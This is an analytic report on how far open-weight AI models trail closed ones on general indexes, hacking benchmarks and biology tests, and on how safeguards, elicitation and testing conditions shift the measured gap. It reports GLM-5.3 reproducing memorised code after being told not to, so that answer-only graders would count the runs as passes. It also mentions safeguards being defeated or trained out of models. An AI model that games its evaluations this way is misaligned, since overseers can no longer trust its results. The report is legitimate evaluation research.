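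| Count from the first closed model with at least its score | Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) | 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| Treat it as level with GPT-5.2 Pro and count from the next better model | GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2) | 5 February 2026 | 2.4 months |

None of these rules is wrong, but they give lags from 2.4 to 8.4 months for the same model on the same index on the same day. The choice of rule could also affect CAISI's estimate of eight months, which is counted from the release of GPT-5, a model that V4 Pro performed "similarly to". If V4 Pro had scored slightly above GPT-5 and CAISI had used the rule in the second row, the lag would have been shorter. CAISI's fitted trend gives the estimate some support, because it also shows the American frontier leading by roughly eight months.

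### Why 8 points came out as four months

Epoch AI puts the average gap for early 2026 at 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. It illustrates that distance with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. Even if the frontier gained 14 points a year, somewhat faster than the pace between those two models, 8 points would take about seven months. Epoch AI's figure of four months therefore looks too short by nearly half.

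The tolerance for near misses explains two of the missing months, since the stricter rule gives six. Much of the rest comes from the fact that the frontier rises only when a new model comes out.

When GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April with a score of 159.4, Kimi K2.6 was 7.8 points behind at 151.6. That score lies between those of GPT-5 (August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025). No closed leader scored that high before Gemini 3 Pro, so Kimi K2.6's lag on 23 April was 5.1 months. If the frontier had instead climbed steadily between those two releases, it would have passed 151.6 in late September, and the lag would have been 6.9 months.

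A score gap therefore can't be turned into months by dividing it by an average pace. The tolerance rule also makes the estimated lag shorter when the data are noisier. When scores are less certain, it is harder to show that a closed model is better, so the open-weight model "matches" a more recent closed one. That may be acceptable for early warning that a capability has spread, but it is a poor basis for claiming that open-weight models have nearly caught up.

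### Public and private tests

The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models were about four to six months behind on the nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. On both kinds, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

The obvious explanation is that open-weight developers more often train on tasks similar to those in public tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. Epoch AI considers this plausible and lists it as one reason its own four-month estimate may be too low. The dispute over V4 Pro fits this pattern, since DeepSeek chose mostly public tests and got the short lag, while CAISI used a partly private set and got the long one.

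However, the explanation isn't secure, partly because of how the models are hosted. People who run private tests don't want to send their questions to a Chinese developer's servers, so they often run the open-weight model through other hosting companies that promise not to keep the data. Those companies sometimes run the model badly, in ways that are hard to detect. These faults lower the open-weight scores and lengthen the measured lag, mostly on the private tests. CAISI avoided this problem with V4 Pro by running the model on hardware it controlled, and it still found a long lag.

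The scores also vary in quality. The researchers found that only six of the 17 benchmarks, three public and three private, had a single independent evaluator testing every model under comparable conditions. For GSM8K, an older mathematics test, about 70% of the scores came from the developers. OpenAI had access to some of FrontierMath, and the "private" ARC-AGI questions pass through the closed developers' systems during testing. Both kinds of exposure could raise closed models' scores and so exaggerate the lag on private tests.

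Many benchmarks never tested the model that would probably have passed a threshold first. The analysis excludes those cases, but identifying them took judgement. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial decisions, and the researchers overruled some of them, always to include more data. The method also favours the side whose models are tested more often, usually the closed side, because the first model to pass a threshold probably did so partly by luck.

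Private tests may also be different kinds of tests from public ones. All three reasoning benchmarks in the analysis were private, so the analysis can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of the subject. CAISI's results raise the same doubt. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on CAISI's hacking set, nearly as much as on PortBench, even though the hacking set is public. Both tests are difficult, and DeepSeek's report doesn't feature either of them.

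A lag measured only on public tests is therefore probably too short, but nobody can yet say by how much. The best available estimate is the difference of about four months in this analysis, though several of the analysis's known errors bias that figure upwards.

### Looking backward and looking forward

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed several of the same thresholds 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. In January, those 4.3 months were a backward-looking lag, which is the age of the level that open-weight models had just reached. They were also the forward-looking lag in September, which is the time until open-weight models would match the new frontier, but the length of that lag was still unknown then.

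Every lag in this section is backward-looking, because a lag can be measured only after the trailing model has caught up. Until then, only a minimum is known. If no open-weight model has matched a closed one after 100 days, the forward-looking lag is more than 100 days.

Risk decisions, such as how urgently to prepare for a new closed model's abilities, usually depend on the forward-looking lag. 2026 provided a test of using the most recent backward-looking lag to forecast it.

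GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, a day before V4 Pro. If CAISI's eight-month gap is used as a forecast, open-weight models would have reached GPT-5.5's level in late December. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by the 27th. Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind on the day its weights came out. Counting back 95 days from 27 July gives 23 April, the release date of GPT-5.5, so Kimi K3 appears to have matched GPT-5.5 on the Artificial Analysis scale in about three months.

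Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American officials and AI leaders "took comfort" in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead, and declared that lead gone. Its evidence was narrower than its headline. In Arena's user votes, Kimi K3 led in front-end coding and beat Opus 4.8 on text, but Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's best model. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well below the leading American ones at hacking. The eight-month forecast failed on one general scale, which is little evidence about other scales or particular dangerous abilities.

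Such forecasts fail mainly because of sudden jumps, which occur on both sides of the gap. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks. In each era, a leading company finds a new technique and pulls ahead, and other developers then learn to copy it. They found that the time open-weight models took to match an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next.

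If that pattern continues, past lags overstate how long the next match will take. But three eras give only two comparisons, and catching the first model of an era is easier than catching the frontier, which keeps moving. That difference may explain why Cloutier and colleagues find open-weight models catching up faster while the analysis of 17 benchmarks shows a growing gap. A new technique could also start a fourth era and reopen the gap, which an average of past lags would not predict.

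A backward-looking lag also doesn't reflect the size of a jump at the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been 93 days behind on 3 December if the leading closed model, Fable 5.2, had scored 500 instead of 368.

### Release dates and unreleased models

All these lags are measured between release dates, but developers can finish a model long before they release it. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI made o3's results public on 20 December 2024 and released the model on 16 April 2025. The lag for an open-weight model that matched o3 would be almost four months longer if measured from the December date.

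The relation between the two kinds of lag is simple:

development lag = release lag + a − b

Here a is how long the closed developer held its finished model before release, and b is how long the open-weight developer held its own. If both waited equally long, the release lag equals the development lag. If the closed developer spent three months on safety testing and the open-weight developer spent one, a release lag of four months means a development lag of six months.

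Developers never release some models, and release others only after a stronger successor exists. Epoch AI gives this as a reason why its estimate may understate the true gap, and Raschka makes the same point about scores that companies may have reached earlier in private. Outsiders can't measure the size of this effect from public data because it depends on models they can't test. Open-weight developers may also have unreleased models, so accounting for unreleased models could widen or narrow the estimated gap, but companies at the frontier have more reason to hold a model back.

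Whether to use the release lag or the development lag depends on the decision. Release dates are right for assessing misuse by the public, because an attacker can't use an unreleased model. A government comparing two countries' research needs the development lag. So does anyone worried about what a company does with its strongest model internally, since lags based on release dates will tend to understate that gap.

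### What a lag is good for

Policy analysts have drawn strong conclusions from these figures. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire called DeepSeek's figure of three to six months broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months. He argued that limits on China's access to computing power had helped produce that lead and that tighter controls could extend it to years. The lag alone can't support that argument, because it measures the gap under existing controls and nobody has measured what the gap would have been without them.

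A lag works better for comparing models on the same index on the same day. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro is 84 days ahead of Amazon's Ergo, and most of the problems with release dates and scoring affect both models alike. A lag can also show a trend, as long as the index, the rule for near misses and the treatment of unreleased models stay fixed. Epoch AI's estimate rose from three months to four and CAISI's fell from eight to six, but neither change meets that condition.

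A lag gives a rough idea of how soon a general level of ability will be available to download. If an early arrival would do more harm than a late one, plans should use the shortest lag rather than the average. Raschka's lags at release range from 64 to 175 days, so a team that needs to be ready before open-weight models reach today's frontier should assume it has only about two months. It should also check the particular ability it is worried about separately.

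## Tests on specific dangerous tasks

General indexes barely cover hacking, so measuring the gap in hacking ability takes separate tests. In its July 2026 study, AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was four months behind closed models on short tasks that each test a narrow skill, and nearly seven months behind on a long simulated attack.

### Short tasks and a simulated network

AISI grades its 70 short tasks by how much experience a person would need to solve them. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, such as a data analyst. Another 25 require one to three years of security experience, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require ten years or more. The tasks cover cryptography, attacks on websites, finding and exploiting software flaws, and reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code). A model's score is its average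 success rate over five attempts at each task.

GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and did about as well on AISI's hacking tasks as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest hacking models of February. Scores were similar at all four levels of difficulty, but the comparison at the expert level is rough because it has only eight tasks, so solving one more raises a model's expert score by 12.5 percentage points. The overall result is more reliable, since it held when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 20 times as many tokens. CAISI, using different tests, also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

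The simulated company network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines spread over four subnetworks. A model starts with access to one part of it and has to work through 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025.

V4 Pro did worse, falling short of Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't one of the best models at hacking even then. V4 Pro's lag on the network is therefore at least seven months, compared with five on the short tasks. AISI's headline range of four to seven months covers GLM-5.2 on both tests but V4 Pro only on the short tasks.

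AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence for two reasons. First, it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks, although its other networks gave broadly similar results. Ten runs on one network give a fair idea of how a model does on that network, but not of how it would do on one with different weaknesses. Second, the number of completed steps doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 stalled because the next step was too hard or because the model had lost track of a long plan.

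Tests by Irregular, a company that assesses AI models for security risks, help with the question of cause. Irregular gave GLM-5.2 short tasks, multi-stage attacks and open-ended research on real software. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the model showed about as much technical depth as GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on short tasks. It completed none of the multi-stage attacks, though it often finished the scouting or the first break-in. Irregular concluded that GLM-5.2's techniques were about as sophisticated as those of the closed models, and that it mainly lacked the ability to sustain a long chain of dependent steps. This makes me more confident that the gap really is wider on long attacks, though not that it is seven months.

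### Averages, thresholds and best attempts

A week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and before it published the weights, UK AISI and CAISI reported results on the same network and on ExploitBench. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then builds the most powerful attack it can. An attack can achieve up to 16 abilities per flaw, and the score is the share that the model achieves. These range from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which means running the attacker's own program on the target.

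Kimi K3 scored 32%, clearly better than the 24% scored by GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. But it achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models averaged 20.

An average can hide a difference like this because ExploitBench gives partial credit. A model that earned 5 of the 16 points on every flaw would score 31% without ever running its own code. Another that earned all 16 points on 13 flaws and none on the rest would score 32%, with 13 working attacks.

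On the network, the size of the gap depends just as heavily on what the testers count:

| Result over ten runs of "The Last Ones" | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Runs that completed the attack | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |
| Steps in the best run | 32 | 32 |

Kimi K3 completed 60% as many steps on average as the leading models, and it completed the attack about one-sixth as often. Comparing only each model's best run shows no gap.

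Averages are most useful for following progress. Open-weight models went from 11 steps to 17 between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and a count of completed attacks would have given little warning of the first success. Averages also help defenders estimate how much routine security work a model can handle. They are a poor basis for deciding whether a release adds a new danger, because a rise from 24% to 32% could mean several working attacks or none.

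For that decision, it is more useful to know whether the model crosses a threshold that matters to an attacker, such as running code on the target or taking over the network. The weakness of a threshold is that someone has to choose it. A model that completes 31 of the 32 steps fails the network takeover threshold, even though an intruder could do a lot of damage before the last step.

The best result from many attempts matters when attackers can retry easily and need to succeed only once. Someone building an attack on V8 can test it privately on their own computer as often as they can afford. Someone inside a company's network may get only one or two tries before an alarm goes off, so the success rate of a single attempt is more relevant. Kimi K3 had one complete success on the network, where a real attacker's failed attempts could set off an alarm, and none on ExploitBench, where a real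 attacker could keep trying.

Zero successes in 41 tries doesn't prove that a model can't achieve arbitrary code execution, because a model with a 5% chance of success on each try would still fail all 41 about one time in eight.

### One success in ten

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this to Kimi K3's rate of 10% and to 65%, midway between the two best models' rates.

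| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at 10% | At 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 65% |
| 3 | 27% | 96% |
| 10 | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 29 | 95% | over 99.9% |

The gap between the two models is 55 percentage points with one attempt, 69 with three and about 5 with 29. An attacker who can make 29 attempts would get nearly the same result from either model, though the weaker one would need more computing and time.

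The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. This is reasonable for ten fresh runs on the same simulated network, because nothing carries over from one run to the next, but it may be badly wrong elsewhere. Suppose a model can always break into one company in ten and never into the other nine. Its success rate across companies is also 10%, but 29 attempts on a resistant company would all fail. In a real network, failed attempts can also alert the defenders and so lower the chance of later success.

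Whether attempts succeed independently matters less to an attacker who doesn't care which companies they break into. With a 10% success rate, an attacker who targets 1,000 companies should expect to break into about 100, even if the successes cluster. This assumes the companies are as weak as the simulated network, but many will be better defended.

The 10% rate is very uncertain. One success in ten runs gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 45% for the true rate. Ten more runs would have about a 2.5% chance of producing a success if the true rate were at the low end of that range, and would almost certainly produce one if it were at the high end. To have a 95% chance of seeing an ability that appears in one run out of ten on average, testers need 29 runs. With ten runs, they would miss it about a third of the time.

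### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. Its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), states that both use the same base model and that every gain came from further training. These are the hacking results on the card:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (1,507 tasks on known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 78.1% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
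| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 40.0% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (solved within six hours, out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 120 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Fable 5 performed about equally on CyberGym, where the 0.7-point difference was within the margin of error. GLM-5.3 scored 24 points lower on ExploitBench and solved about half as many ExploitGym tasks as Fable 5.

These results suggest that GLM-5.3 had caught up at finding flaws but not at exploiting them, though some of the apparent parity probably arises because CyberGym doesn't separate strong models well. All eight models on Z.ai's card scored between 77% and 85%, and even GLM-5.2 was less than 7 points behind Fable 5. If GLM-5.3 had caught up only at finding flaws, that would be good news for defenders, who can repair a flaw without building an attack on it.

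CyberGym is also an imperfect measure of finding new flaws. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that the benchmark's paper reports 759 crashes, of which people confirmed only nine as previously unknown vulnerabilities. Causing a crash does not necessarily mean finding a flaw worth repairing, so two models could cause the same number of crashes while one model's results need far more human checking.

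In its comparison, Z.ai's card labels Anthropic's model "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)" without explaining the fallback. If another model handled some of the tasks, Fable 5's own scores could be different. The card also gives detailed test settings for GLM-5.3 but not for the American models, so readers can't tell whether all the models ran under the same conditions.

Japan's AI Safety Institute ran ExploitBench independently. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 surprisingly scored lower than GLM-5.2 in the first run, averaging 0.61 points out of 16 compared with 2.80. The logs showed that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks. After the institute changed how its test software handled the models' reasoning and ran both again, GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points and GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37.

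On these corrected runs, the threshold count separated the models more sharply than the average did:

| Model | Average score, out of 16 | Tasks in the top tier, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 |

To reach the top tier, a model must control which instruction the program runs next or achieve arbitrary code execution. GLM-5.3's average was 1.6 times Opus 4.8's, but it reached the top tier eight times as often. The institute reran only the two GLM models, so the table may slightly exaggerate their lead over Opus 4.8. The institute's score for Opus 4.8 works out to 33%, compared with 38% in CAISI's July report and 40% on Z.ai's card.

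Counting the best of several tries also raises a score. The Japanese institute allowed one try per task, while CAISI took the best of three and scored GLM-5.3 at about 9.8 points. Z.ai also combined three tries but got only 8.70, so the number of tries doesn't explain the whole difference between CAISI's score and the institute's. Test settings probably account for some of it.

### How far behind GLM-5.3 was

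CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September 2026. It called the model the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In mid-October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a longer lag for the same model, based on Epoch AI's hacking index.

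Most of that difference could come from the estimates' different end dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on the hacking index, between GPT-5.4 (157, March) and GPT-5.5 (162, April). The gap is roughly six to seven months if counted from those two models to mid-October, but about four to five if counted to GLM-5.3's launch in mid-August, which is close to CAISI's estimate.

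A company that wants to know how old the freely available level of hacking ability is should measure the lag up to the present. The lag at launch is a better measure of how quickly open-weight developers catch up. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lead the index at 171 each, 11 points above GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores on the index come from only a few tests.

In July, AISI left open whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. There is now a partial answer. GLM-5.3 still scores below both models on the hacking index, but AsiaOne reports that in Anthropic's own tests it built working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete attacks without human help.

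Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of a free competitor, but no obvious reason to exaggerate how well that competitor performs against its own specialist model. CAISI's ExploitBench results are also consistent with Anthropic's. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 about 9.8 points out of 16, or 61%, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview in July, though it may have counted repeated tries differently. The four-month lag looks plausible, at least for building attacks.

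Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on long, multi-stage attack scenarios, a type GLM-5.2 had never completed. GLM-5.3 finished three of 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne notes that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, although the tests weren't identical. Because GLM-5.3's score counts any scenario it completed at least once, it doesn't show how reliably the model could repeat those successes.

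The results for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 suggest that the gap with closed models is smallest on short, well-defined tasks and widest on long chains of dependent steps. The comparisons involve different closed models and different testers, so I wouldn't put a number on the pattern. A model that matches closed models on short tasks may still be unable to run a whole attack by itself, but it may be enough for a skilled attacker who can do the planning.

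### Code remembered from training

Irregular also examined how GLM-5.3 reached its answers. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted flaws into open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined.

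Memory helps because a model that remembers the original program can look for what has changed. This comparison is far less useful in a real search for unknown flaws, because the remembered version contains the same flaw. A high score on such a test can therefore overstate how well a model would do on real software. In some runs, the remembered code only supported a finding the model had already made, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that the model would have failed four times in five without its memory.

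Using memory wasn't cheating in that test, because no rule forbade it. GLM-5.3 did cheat in separate tests, where the researchers had explicitly told it not to output code from memory. According to Pogorelec, it repeatedly reproduced such code word for word and used it to reach correct answers. A grader that checked only the answers would have counted these runs as successes.

Remembered code distorts the measured capability gap if it raises one model's score more than the other's. Irregular had seen closed models use remembered code too, so correcting only GLM-5.3's score would bias the comparison. If both models benefit equally, the measured gap may be about right even though both scores are too high. Irregular's published findings don't show which model benefits more. Switching off internet access doesn't solve the problem, because the code is already in the model. New or privately written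 programs would be a better test.

### How far the hacking results carry over

The flaws in ExploitBench and their patches are public, and Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that models may have seen analyses or even working attacks during training. The test also runs V8 on its own, without the further protections of a complete browser, such as the sandbox that keeps a web page's code from reaching the rest of the computer. 日本時事新聞 reports that the institute therefore doesn't treat GLM-5.3's results as evidence that it can break into a real browser or find unknown flaws.

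Developers can also train for this kind of test. Z.ai's card describes GLM-5.3's hacking ability as "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. Yet Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Both accounts can be true, because training for one skill can improve others unexpectedly. Practice can also produce real skill, so a higher score after training isn't necessarily misleading. But performance may improve more on tasks that resemble the practice than on the work attackers actually do.

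Some evidence suggests that GLM-5.3's progress reflects more than familiarity with public benchmarks. It completed three multi-stage scenarios from Irregular's own test suite, while GLM-5.2 completed none. Z.ai also more than doubled its ExploitBench score in two months without training a new base model. Because scores can jump this quickly, past lags are a poor basis for forecasting future ones.

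The simulated network has different limits. It was built with a path for the attacker to follow, and the test starts after the first break-in. UK AISI and CAISI note that the network has no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. They conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access. That is a serious ability, but the test doesn't show how any of these models would do against a well-defended company.

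Active defenders would lower every model's success rate and would probably widen the gap between models. A weaker model makes more failed attempts, and each one gives defenders another chance to notice the attack. This is a guess, because none of these studies tested the same pair of models with and without defenders.

The amount of testing differs between models too. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it before the weights came out. They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, while the other models had results from more tests and more kinds of hacking. A lag calculated from Kimi K3's overall score would mostly reflect its ability to exploit flaws in a single piece of software.

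### Biology

Comparable measurements are scarce in biology. CAISI included sensitive biological questions in its report on GLM-5.2 and found that the model answered more of them, in more detail, than the American models did. But the test measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, not whether the answer is accurate. A model that confidently gave wrong instructions could look more dangerous than one that knew the right answer and refused.

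General science tests are not a substitute for tests on specific dangerous tasks. GPQA Diamond includes biology, but strong models all score near the maximum, and its questions cover graduate-level science rather than the practical work of producing something dangerous.

One estimate covers biology directly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, citing a TechCrunch report on tests by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. GLM-5.2 came out about two months after those models, so the estimate could mean that it had roughly caught up with them or was still a few months short. The estimate also combines two fields, and the biology gap could be much larger or smaller than the hacking gap.

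The shortage is probably because checking whether biological instructions would work takes experts or a laboratory, and publishing the tasks could be risky. By contrast, a program can check in seconds whether an attack on V8 works. Until someone publishes a biology test with separate scores for open-weight and closed models, a regulator has no good basis for assuming either that the lag is four months or that it is longer.

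## How effort, budget and safeguards change the measured gap

GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks SaferAI tested it on. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it, The Next Web reports. Counting every refusal as a failure would have made GLM-5.2 look far better at hacking than Opus 4.7, even though SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be a few months behind.

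### Three gaps between the same two models

The released gap is the difference in capability between two models as the public gets them, with their safeguards on. The tested gap is the difference on a standard test with ordinary effort, usually after the closed model's developer has switched off its filters. The best-effort gap is the difference after a capable group has done all it can with each model to raise its performance.

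These invented scores on a hacking test show how far apart the three can be:

| Condition | Closed model | Open-weight model | Closed model's lead, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 5% | 40% | −35 |
| Ordinary test | 60% | 45% | 15 |
| Best effort | 70% | 60% | 10 |

The released gap applies to someone with an ordinary account. For a security team that the closed developer has approved, the gap is closer to the tested gap. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. The best-effort gap matters to a government laboratory or a developer that can work freely on both models.

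A well-funded attacker can retrain the open-weight model but can reach the closed one only through its safeguards, so in the example they would compare 60% for the open-weight model with 5% for the closed one. If they found a way past the safeguards, the closed model's 5% would rise, perhaps to 60%. Casper and colleagues note that people have already published thousands of open-weight models with the safeguards trained out, so beginners can get part of the benefit of retraining without any skill.

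*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that developers describe the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they run a test. Skill and money probably matter most for choosing a row of the table, since they determine whether an attacker can retrain a model or must use it unchanged.

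Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques usually defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards but never those of the Claude models they tested. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude. Their result doesn't extend to every closed model.

Refusals also depend on how a request is worded. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack. A high refusal rate on openly malicious requests is therefore weak evidence that a model won't help with an attack.

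FAR.AI's *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measures how much a single model's dangerous abilities increase when someone removes its safeguards. In the open-weight Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, the increase was greater for larger models. Testing an open-weight model only as released may therefore become more misleading as models grow.

### The elicitation gap

A model's elicitation gap is the difference between what a capable group can get from it and what an ordinary test finds. If e is the elicitation gap, then for two models A and B:

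tested gap = best-effort gap − (e_A − e_B)

In the invented example, the closed model gains 10 points from extra effort and the open-weight model gains 15. The tested gap is therefore 10 − (10 − 15) = 15 points. If both models gained equally, extra effort would not change the gap.

The two elicitation gaps can differ greatly. In the Japanese institute's first run of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 earned about 7% of the points it earned after the institute changed its test software. A comparison based on that first run would mostly have measured a fault in the set-up.

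### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to measure the best-effort ability of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker would modify. They therefore trained gpt-oss to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

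"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an attacker who has technical expertise and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. It evaluates whether gpt-oss, once modified by such an attacker, would be more capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model, or add much to what people could already download.

In biology, the further training raised several scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. The model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge but scored below o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In separate tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's open-weight R1-0528 with web browsing.

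The modified gpt-oss was generally the best open-weight model in biology, but on most tests at least one of the others scored at or near the level of the unmodified version. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability.

Further training improved gpt-oss's hacking ability much less. Its scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Removing refusals did not help because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches.

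These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help to create known biological threats. If gpt-oss remained below o3 overall even after the worst-case training, it was presumably below the threshold too.

The comparison was uneven, mostly in ways that made releasing gpt-oss look riskier. Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rival open-weight models the same training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. They also made no comparable effort to maximise o3's performance, which probably made gpt-oss look closer to o3 than it was.

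The more serious doubt is whether the researchers found the worst case. They acknowledge that their training data were limited, their tools were simple and a better-equipped group might have got more from the model. In hacking, they compared it only with o3, so they had no direct evidence of how much it could do beyond what other open-weight models already could.

Every model that Wallace and colleagues evaluated was well below OpenAI's High threshold for hacking. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step network attack in one of ten runs, without any worst-case training by the testers. The two studies used different networks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but nobody could now use the gpt-oss result to show that open-weight models can't carry out a long attack.

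The comparison models are also out of date. Staying below o3 is of little use in judging a release today, because better open-weight models are already available. By August 2025, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so o3 wasn't its most worrying model there even then. Testing a modified model before release is still useful, but it needs new comparison models each time.

### Uneven testing conditions

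Most evaluations involve less effort than the gpt-oss study, and they rarely treat open-weight and closed models identically. In its capability tests, CAISI turned off system-level safeguards, such as separate filters, on the closed models. It kept model-level safeguards, which are refusals that developers train into the model, on every model. UK AISI and CAISI also turned off system-level safeguards on the closed models they compared with Kimi K3.

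| Testing choice | Likely effect on the scores | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| System-level safeguards off for closed models | Raises closed scores above what ordinary users would get | Overstates the closed lead for those users, but gives a better measure of ability |
| Trained refusals left in place | Lowers the score of whichever model refuses more | Understates the closed lead in ability if the closed model refuses more |
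| A developer's own prompt | Raises the score of the model it suits | Narrows the gap if it suits the open-weight model |
| No special tuning of open-weight models | Leaves their scores below their best | Overstates the closed lead if closed models need less tuning |
| The same token limit for every model | Lowers the score of models that need more tokens | Could favour either side |

CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score in a fixed format. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. A loss of five percentage points on SMT 2025 would have turned GLM-5.2's 2.8-point lead over Mythos Preview into a 2.2-point deficit. The prompt may have raised scores partly by making answers easier to grade, which would correct a fault in the test rather than improve the model's mathematics.

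AISI didn't tune its hacking tests to the open-weight models, so its estimate that they lag closed models by four to seven months is probably slightly too high. The error could be smaller if tuning would also have helped the closed models.

CAISI's token limits are closer to a cost limit than they first appear. CAISI counts each output token in full, each unique input token at 23%, and adds 2% of all input tokens, including those the model reads again. An agent that writes 400,000 tokens and reads a million unique ones, or 10 million including repeats, uses 830,000 of its budget:

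400,000 + 0.23 × 1,000,000 + 0.02 × 10,000,000 = 830,000

A model that reasons at length uses up this budget faster than one that reads a lot and writes little. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', and lists the token budget, system prompt and agent software as likely reasons.

### Gains after release

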